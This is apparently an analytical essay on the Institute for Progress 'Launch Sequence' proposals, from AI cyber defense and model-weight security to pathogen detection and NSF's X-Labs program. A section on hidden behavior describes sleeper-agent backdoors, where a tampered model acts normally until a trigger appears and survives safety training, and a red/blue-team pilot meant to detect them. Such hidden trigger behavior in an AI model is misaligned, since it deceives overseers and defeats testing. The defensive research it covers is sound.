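AI companies began to do some of this themselves in 2026. In April, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organizations to secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. According to *The Defenders Window*, a report by the security company LRQA, only about 50 firms had access to Glasswing, while another program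 was open to thousands of verified defenders. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*, reports that OpenAI launched Patch the Planet in June to help open-source projects.

These programs resemble the early access that Brundage wanted, though the companies had their own reasons for starting them and could choose whom to help. Glasswing went to organizations such as Intel, which already employ many engineers. A small hospital would benefit indirectly if its suppliers fixed their products, but it would still have to install the fixes.

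Fixing flaws has proved slower than finding them. Friesen (2026), in *An AI bug hunt leaves months of work for the security team*, reports that Microsoft's automated search for flaws in Linux left a great deal of checking and repair to do. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says AI helps defenders if they combine it with trusted access, quick decisions about what matters most and an effective way to make repairs. Otherwise, it says, attackers will find and use flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

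Some security flaws will remain hard to repair automatically, however good the models become. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, points out that many flaws depend on what a program is for and who should be allowed to do what, which the code may not record. For example, an AI may be unable to tell whether a hospital's software is wrong until someone there decides whether a contractor should see patients' records. Modern programs also interact with systems at other organizations that don't share their code.

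Attackers need much less skill than they did when Brundage wrote. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attacks would be harder, because the researchers switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But an unpatched hospital is in more danger if an attack costs hundreds of dollars instead of the wages of an expert team.

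### Proofs for mathematics and software

If a program comes with a mathematical proof that it can't fail in a certain way, nobody has to search for that flaw. In *The Infinity Project*, Patrick Shafto proposes using AI to formalize all of mathematics within five years, to give science and cybersecurity firmer mathematical foundations. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step, which takes experts a long time by hand. The project would build what the Institute for Progress page calls infrastructure for anyone to produce and verify a proof.

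Shafto is a professor at Rutgers and also runs expMath, a DARPA program on AI and mathematics that began before the essay. Slashdot's *Could a 'Math Genius' AI Co-author Proofs Within Three Years?* reports that Shafto showed a slide in April 2025 with the claim that OpenAI's o1 model "continues to abjectly fail at basic math". *Autoformalization and the future of math and science* (Shafto, February 2026) divides the progress of AI mathematics into ages, including a "Millennium prize age" named after a set of famous problems with million-dollar prizes.

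Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about prime numbers, and released the proof in November 2026. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a proof-checking language. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

AI can therefore produce and check proofs far above the level Shafto's slide described, and this happened without the Infinity Project. Two of Shafto's aims are still unmet. Proving one important theorem doesn't formalize the rest of mathematics, and a specialist's success with an employer's own AI doesn't mean "anyone" can do the same. A complete public library would still be useful because scientists and engineers could look up a result and build on it without having to check the original proof.

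Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They worked on the compiled code, which is the form a computer runs. For some libraries, this offers an alternative to the Great Refactor, since maintainers can keep the C code and don't have to learn Rust. Bradley and Sastry had expected translation into Rust to come first and make such proofs easier.

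A year earlier, the foreword had described proofs for all critical software as ruinously expensive. The 123 libraries are a small part of that software. A proof also covers only the properties someone has specified, and, as Saxe argues, specifications never capture exactly what people want from a program. Rust and formal proof both work best against errors that are easy to define, such as reading past the end of a block of memory.

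### Protecting and checking AI systems

A hospital that lets an AI assistant change its software also has to trust the assistant. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo proposes protecting AI systems from theft, sabotage and secret modification. A thief would most want a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The security levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND that Nevo helped write. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 criminal groups or insiders, and level 5 the most capable governments, even when the system is their top priority.

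Nevo agrees with the foreword that companies spend too little on protection, and adds that a company that slowed down to improve security could fall behind its rivals. The essay says that Google DeepMind had planned only level 2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3.

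The proposal is a government effort of two to three years covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and security operations. US intelligence and military teams would attack the defenses every quarter to test them, and employees would be screened better. The most expensive part is a data center that could withstand a hostile government. Officials would study whether it was possible, build small prototypes that ran models but didn't train large ones, and then build the full version. The full version would cost tens of billions of dollars, according to an estimate in the Institute for Progress essay. The government would own the data center and run it with private partners.

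Nevo wants these tools ready but wouldn't require companies to use them yet. This makes the plan easier to accept, because security at this level could slow down research. But somebody would still have to decide when a model had become important enough to protect, and a spy might steal it before then. The prototypes would help, since they could house a valuable model at short notice.

A task force of specialists has been working toward the same goal. Before the proposal came out, the Institute for Security and Technology described the newly established task force in *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI*, its comments on the government's 2025 AI plan. The task force wanted companies to be able to reach level 5 within one to three months of deciding to. It has more than 50 participants, according to the same institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In May 2026, *SL5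 Standard for AI Security* set out the first version of the requirements. Companies can now see what they would have to do, but the buildings, special hardware and government testing are still a much larger task.

#### Hidden behavior

*Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Miyazono, founder of the nonprofit Atlas Computing, is about the risk that someone tampers with a model during training so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Miyazono cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately gave models this behavior and standard safety training failed to remove it. An ordinary test may miss the behavior because the tester doesn't know the trigger.

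Miyazono proposes a $250 million pilot under a new AI Security Office, which the Departments of Commerce and Defense would run together. Red teams would tamper with models, and blue teams would try to detect or prevent the tampering. The office would have fewer than 200 employees and spend about 80% of its budget outside government. If the pilot succeeded, Congress could expand it into a program costing billions.

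Miyazono picks sleeper agents because a method that reliably found them might solve much of the wider problem of knowing whether to trust a model. But the criteria for judging the pilot are weak. They include the quality of its studies, the value of a planned exercise and how well the red teams' tampering works. The pilot could do well on all of these without finding a defense. A better test would be whether the blue teams could pick out the altered models from a mixed set without knowing how many there were.

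The intelligence community's research agency already had a program, TrojAI, on hidden behavior in AI models, but Miyazono considered it too small and too distant from leading developers. DARPA's *SABER* describes another federal program, which is building a team to test AI-enabled systems for use on the battlefield. This program covers part of the red-team work Miyazono proposed, but it concentrates on military systems, whereas Miyazono wanted to test the companies that train the most capable models.

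#### Chips that can prove how people use them

*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Nora Ammann and David "davidad" Dalrymple, proposes AI chips that would let a developer prove its model passed a safety test without handing the model to an inspector. It compares them to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove how far their cars had been driven.

The design adds a second processor, called a guarantee processor, beside the AI chip. It connects to the chip's data path, so it can monitor the work even if the other hardware can't be trusted. It could then issue a cryptographic statement, for example that a model passed a certain evaluation or that training used no more than a stated amount of computing power, without revealing the model. If someone opened the sealed enclosure, the system would erase its secrets and disable the chip. Cryptography alone could prove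 some of the same claims, but according to the proposal, it still takes far too much computing power to use for AI.

Ammann and Dalrymple, writing in a personal capacity, ask for about $30 million over three years for a DARPA-style program or a focused research organization. The money would pay for a working prototype and an open design that chipmakers could develop further. Ammann and Dalrymple stress that outsiders should be able to inspect the design for hidden weaknesses.

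Timing is a problem because the authors want the technology in the data centers of the next few years, which they expect to contain most future AI hardware. A three-year project that started when they published would not produce its prototype until August 2028, and manufacturers would then need time to build the technology into their chips. Older chips would remain in use without it.

The idea is also in tension with the foreword's criticism of licensing, because the same processor could stop anyone without a license from training a model above a set size. Ammann and Dalrymple present this as an option, and checking a claim is different from restricting what an owner can do. But a buyer in another country might still worry that the US would later change the rules through a software update.

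### Detecting new pathogens

In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Simon Grimm proposes an early warning system for disease. Most laboratory tests look for a particular germ, so they can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it can pick up an unknown virus. Grimm wants to generate enough of this data for AI to detect new outbreaks reliably.

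The program would cost up to $100 million a year and take two to three years to build. Sequencing results would be available within one or two days. Grimm compares it to the National Weather Service, which covered the country with radars and made its measurements public. The system would be the centerpiece of Biothreat Radar, a detection program that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recently announced.

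Grimm had made a similar case in *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*, which noted that American companies dominated the sequencing market but that no government program used metagenomics at scale. This proposal probably depends more on public money than the software projects do, because AI companies have a commercial interest in secure software, while no hospital or sequencing company earns much by warning the whole country about an outbreak.

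An earlier warning is useful only if officials then confirm that an unfamiliar sequence came from a dangerous pathogen, find out how far it has spread, and get tests and protective equipment to where they are needed. The $100 million a year would give them more time to do this.

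## How proposals are chosen, written and taken up, with X-Labs as the example

IFP invited authors to write the 2025 proposals. On 23 January 2026 it opened the process to anyone, with a public request for proposals (RFP) that has no deadline. It also widened the subject beyond science and security to include projects that would help institutions adapt to rapid change caused by AI.

### From pitch to project plan

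Applicants start with a pitch of 200–400 words, which must explain why a problem matters, why the market won't solve it fast enough and what they would build. AI must be an important part of either the problem or the solution. If the pitch succeeds, the applicant writes a longer outline, and if that is promising, IFP's staff help turn it into a project plan of under 2,000 words. Outside experts comment along the way. IFP expects to publish the plan 8–14 weeks after accepting the pitch.

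IFP pays authors $10,000 on publication. People with an idea but no time to develop it can get $1,000 if IFP publishes a plan based on it, and IFP pays the same to anyone who recommends a successful author. The Future Fund, an early funder of IFP, ran a competition in 2022 that rewarded the public for project ideas. IFP also rewards ideas but pays most for finished plans.

IFP especially wants authors who would run the project themselves. This should make the plans more realistic, but an author who hopes to lead a project also has a reason to make it sound cheap and urgent. The panel of advisers could check for this. Its members are Tom Kalil, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy; Matt Clifford and Kathleen Fisher, the chair and chief executive of the British research agency ARIA; the Harvard geneticist George Church; and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Several of them could also help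 an author reach funders.

### Getting officials' attention

Fourteen people from government, companies and research groups supplied statements for the collection's page, according to the Institute for Progress. They include Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator from New Mexico, and Abigail Ball, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass. Such names suggest to officials that the ideas have support in both parties. The statements are weaker evidence about the projects themselves, because only five refer to the collection, and one of those, by Gerry Petrella of Microsoft, misnames it "The Launch Project".

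Heinrich comes closest to describing a use for the proposals. He promotes the American Science Acceleration Project, which aims to make scientific progress ten times faster by 2030, and thanks IFP for coordinating "AI Moonshot proposals" to guide it. This gave the collection an audience in Congress, although Heinrich doesn't commit to any particular proposal.

A few months earlier, in May 2025, Santi Ruiz of IFP was delivering a policy playbook by hand to every congressional office, according to TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress co-founder on R&D reform, replication crisis* (2025). This was probably the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, which contained Caleb Watney's first memo on X-Labs, *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*. If so, congressional staff could have read about X-Labs before the Launch Sequence existed.

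### Finding money and a builder

The 2025 proposals were mostly for the federal government to fund. IFP aimed the 2026 call at philanthropists as well as officials because much more private money had become available. The OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative was moving most of its philanthropic spending to AI projects to fight disease. IFP says funders and officials were asking it where such money should go.

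Philanthropy had also helped the first proposals. The fund for failed drugs' files did not have to wait for Congress, and IFP and other funders gave Herbie Bradley grants to explore starting a nonprofit for the Great Refactor. *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs* is an interview by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) with Sam Rodriques, who helped invent the focused research organization (FRO). He says philanthropists can act fast but often match projects with donors in an ad hoc way, whereas federal agencies can hold open competitions with predictable rules.

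The first plan published after the call already had a donor and a team. IFP's *The Deliverome Project* (27 May 2026) concerns medicines that must reach particular cells. Each has a payload, which might edit a gene or kill a cancer cell, and a vehicle that carries it. The vehicle targets the right cells by attaching to a protein on their surface. A good target protein appears on few other kinds of cell and quickly pulls the payload inside.

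Few known proteins both take in cargo quickly and are limited to one type of cell. The transferrin receptor is fast but present in many tissues, while CD45 is mostly limited to immune cells but too slow. The plan's main example is RNA interference, a method of switching off genes whose discovery won a Nobel Prize in 2006. For more than a decade, it worked in lab dishes but not in patients. Then researchers found a suitable protein on liver cells, and nearly all approved medicines of this type still treat the liver.

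The project would measure how common each surface protein is in different tissues and how well it brings cargo into cells, then publish the data. More than 80% of the antibody-drug conjugates in development, which include many cancer drugs, target the same 11 proteins. A company that paid to find new targets would help competitors, who could design a slightly better drug for the same target. The project aims to increase the number of usable targets tenfold within five years.

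Its authors are launching an FRO, Deliverome Bio, to do the work. The first phase would cost $10 million over two years and employ 12 people to develop the methods. The second would apply them to every healthy tissue over three years, for more than $25 million. Radial, part of the Astera Institute, provided seed funding, but IFP doesn't say how much, so the $10 million budget may not all be in hand. IFP also doesn't say whether it introduced the authors to Radial. In January, Radial had asked for better ways of delivering drugs to specific tissues, so the project matched its interests.

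By September 2026, the Deliverome Project was still the only new plan on the collection's page, although eight months was long enough to produce several at IFP's stated pace. Others may have been in preparation, but the open call had not yet made the collection grow quickly.

### X-Labs, from memo to federal program

The US government has moved more slowly than the Deliverome Project's donor, but with far more money. The idea behind X-Labs goes back to 2020, when Adam Marblestone and Rodriques proposed FROs to federal research agencies in a policy memo. Daniel Correa, who championed the memo and now heads FAS, writes that the agencies weren't ready. Philanthropists funded FROs instead, and Marblestone's nonprofit, Convergent Research, has launched at least ten. In *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, Correa (2026) credits them with the largest map yet of how drugs interact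 with their targets and a 27-fold fall in the cost of measuring proteins.

Congress made federal support easier in 2022 with the CHIPS and Science Act, which created a directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships at the National Science Foundation (NSF) that can use flexible agreements under Other Transaction Authority. Congress also told NSF to consider new ways of funding research. In September 2023, NSF announced a partnership with IFP to design experiments on how to fund research, according to the newsletter Heterodox STEM.

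Watney's memo of spring 2025 asked the White House to coordinate 20 X-Labs by 2026, using money from the existing budgets of NSF, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy. The Launch Sequence version that August raised the number to 25 and put more emphasis on AI. Both have the same four kinds of award:

- **X01 (Excellence)** pays for institutes that do open-ended basic science. The government would choose excellent people and let them decide what to study.
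- **X02 (Execution)** pays a team to build a missing tool or dataset, much like an FRO.
- **X03 (Experimentation)** pays organizations that pass the money on to promising people and early ideas.
- **X04 (Exploration)** gives new teams $1–3 million over two years to prepare for a full award.

Each full lab would get $10–50 million a year for seven years. No more than 70% could win a second term, so at least eight of the first 25 would have to close or find other money. The limit is meant to make room for newcomers, but it could also end a successful lab's funding.

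Watney starts with the R01, the standard NIH grant, which typically gives one lead scientist about $600,000 a year for three to five years to carry out a project described in advance. He considers such grants too small for large AI projects, a point also made in the foreword. University laboratories also rely on students and junior researchers, who leave after a few years and take their skills with them. In the Launch Sequence essay, IFP points out that Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, came from the philanthropically funded Arc Institute, while AlphaFold and a system for predicting crystals came from Google's laboratories.

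These examples show the value of large, stable teams. They are weaker evidence that public money is needed, since companies and donors paid for all three. The case for government funding is stronger where nobody can sell the result or donors can't afford the work.

On 12 December 2025, NSF asked for comments on a similar program called Tech Labs, for which FAS reported a budget of up to $1 billion. The same month, Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to apply the X-Labs model to NIH. His bill is presumably the "bipartisan bill" that IFP lists among the results of Watney's essay. NSF launched Tech Labs on 14 May 2026 under a new name, NSF X-Labs, with $1.5 billion for the next decade.

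### What NSF adopted

NSF kept the size of Watney's awards but changed much of the rest.

| | Watney's Launch Sequence proposal | NSF X-Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | Probably NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy | NSF |
| Scale | 25 labs | $1.5 billion over ten years, with no fixed number of labs |
| Full award | $10–50 million a year for seven years | $10–50 million a year for two to three years, with possible renewal |
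| Preparation | $1–3 million over two years | Up to $1.5 million over nine months |
| Kinds of lab | Basic science, tool-building and regranting | Teams building technology on topics that NSF chooses |
| Payment | Block grants | Payments tied to milestones |
| Legal basis | Other Transaction Authority | Other Transaction Authority |

Watney's 25 labs would have cost between $250 million and $1.25 billion a year. NSF's average of $150 million a year could support 15 labs at the lowest cost per lab or three at the highest. The bigger change is that NSF decides what to study. It can also stop paying a team that misses its milestones. These two features make the program most like Watney's X02 award. It has no equivalent of the open-ended institutes in X01 or the regranting organizations in X03.

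The American Institute of Physics report on the Tech Labs notice, *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams*, quotes Watney as wanting the same approach for "more blue sky, basic research". NSF instead emphasized technology that private investors could later take over. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads NSF's new directorate, gave the internet as an example of what the program might produce.

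AI also became less central. In May, NSF invited proposals on parts for connecting quantum systems and on scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, which could include AI that improves images. In September, it added three topics: AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics." It has since renamed the AI topic "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems" and asked the public to suggest more topics. Better instruments could supply data for AI, as The Launch Sequence proposes, but NSF chose several fields in which it thinks American competitiveness is at stake.

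NSF announced its first selections on 7 December 2026, inviting seven teams working on scientific instruments to negotiate preparatory awards. One team, Q-BIOM, wants to use fluorescent proteins as quantum sensors inside living cells. It was chosen from more than 300 applicants and may receive up to $1.5 million, according to the Chicago Quantum Exchange, which hosts the team. Q-BIOM is led by Qualla Labs, a company that grew out of the University of Chicago, so the program draws on university research even though it is meant for work outside traditional institutions.

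If all seven teams later won $50 million a year, they would cost more than twice the program's average annual budget, even if NSF funded no other topic. NSF will therefore have to turn some away or give them less. NSF's timetable for the quantum topic expected the preparatory phase to begin in December 2026 and full awards in September 2027, two years after Watney's essay.

### How much credit IFP deserves

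IFP claimed in January 2026 that Watney's proposal had "inspired" a billion-dollar NSF program. NSF had only asked for comments by then, and the program was still called Tech Labs. The claim is more convincing now that the program has been renamed X-Labs and its awards are set at $10–50 million a year, the same range as in both versions of Watney's proposal.

IFP also had good access to NSF. The two had been partners since 2023, and Gianchandani, whose directorate runs X-Labs, wrote one of the endorsements on the collection's page, praising its optimism but not mentioning X-Labs. But Watney and a colleague at IFP could presumably have reached NSF without the Launch Sequence. IFP's article in the *Wall Street Journal* about funding such organizations appeared on the same day as the Tech Labs notice, which suggests coordination or advance knowledge but doesn't establish who influenced whom.

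Much of what NSF adopted is older than the collection. Its program most closely resembles an FRO, which Marblestone and Rodriques had proposed five years earlier. Correa said in the FAS interview that the government's AI Action Plan had already included independent laboratories. That plan came out in July 2025, weeks before the Launch Sequence. Watney told AIP that the idea of flexible block grants had been "bubbling up in the ecosystem for a little bit".

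NSF credits think tanks, metascience experts, study commissions and the wider scientific community, without naming any of them. Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, interviewed Gianchandani and Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs. Russell traced the discussion back to the early debates about FROs, and Gianchandani emphasized that Congress had wanted NSF to experiment. Ruiz has represented IFP, so both interviewees had an easy opportunity to credit it first.

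Correa credits both groups. He says FROs showed that the model could work, and "sharp policy thinking" from Watney nudged the government toward using it on a larger scale. Correa had backed the 2020 memo, so he has an interest in crediting FROs, but his account fits the dates. "Inspired" is reasonable for the name and probably for the size of the awards, but too strong for the idea itself. The Launch Sequence essay mostly restated a design that Watney had published that spring.

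### The dispute over X-Labs

Some researchers dislike IFP's role. Jennifer Woods, who helps university researchers find funding, learned about the think tank at a conference and urged readers of Heterodox STEM to tell NSF what they thought of its plans. One reader complained that IFP seemed to have no scientists on staff, and added that the article explained where the "bizarre" call for X-Labs had come from. Another wanted parallel organizations that would embarrass today's academic, industrial and government bureaucracies and hasten their end. These are only a few comments, but they point to a difference in access. IFP was already working with NSF before many of the people affected had heard of the think tank.

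Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, has made a more detailed case in *Science* against using government money to expand independent laboratories, although his earlier research found benefits in the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's practice of giving scientists long-term support that isn't tied to a project. *The $1.5 Billion Fairy Tale* (Pacheco-Torgal, 2026) summarizes what appears to be the same essay. According to this summary, grants are bureaucratic and conservative, but block-funded institutes would create their own hierarchies and give a few managers power over everyone else's work, while a scientist with a personal grant is freer to move or disagree.

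This objection applies most directly to Watney's X01 institutes, whose leaders would control a large budget for seven years. The 70% limit on renewals would keep the institutes from all becoming permanent, but it wouldn't protect a researcher who fell out with a director during those seven years. NSF's milestones give managers less freedom. But NSF also requires X-Lab researchers to work full time on the project after the preparatory phase, so they may find it harder to leave than university scientists with their own grants.

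A more immediate worry is that NSF could cut other directorates by as much as 30% to pay for the program, as Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’* reports. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, thinks the Trump administration wants to move money from basic research into an experiment. NSF had no permanent director at the time, and in April the administration had dismissed all 22 members of the board that oversees the agency.

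Correa replies that the money comes from the new directorate's own budget and amounts to about 2% of NSF's. The 2% figure is about right, since X-Labs will cost an average of $150 million a year and NSF's 2026 budget is $8.75 billion. The program alone therefore can't explain cuts of 30% across the agency. Lane's concern about the administration's priorities remains, because officials could shrink basic research for other reasons and point to X-Labs as a replacement.

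Correa also argues that government has often expanded what philanthropists tried first. In 2003, Paul Allen put $100 million into an institute that mapped gene activity in the mouse brain, and later federal brain research relied on that map. FROs may be at a similar stage, but the best-known examples of their success come from people who promote the model. Nobody has compared FROs' results with what the same money would have achieved through ordinary grants. Watney told AIP that NSF seemed willing to collect data for such a comparison, and that a true experiment needs "some way for the thing to fail".
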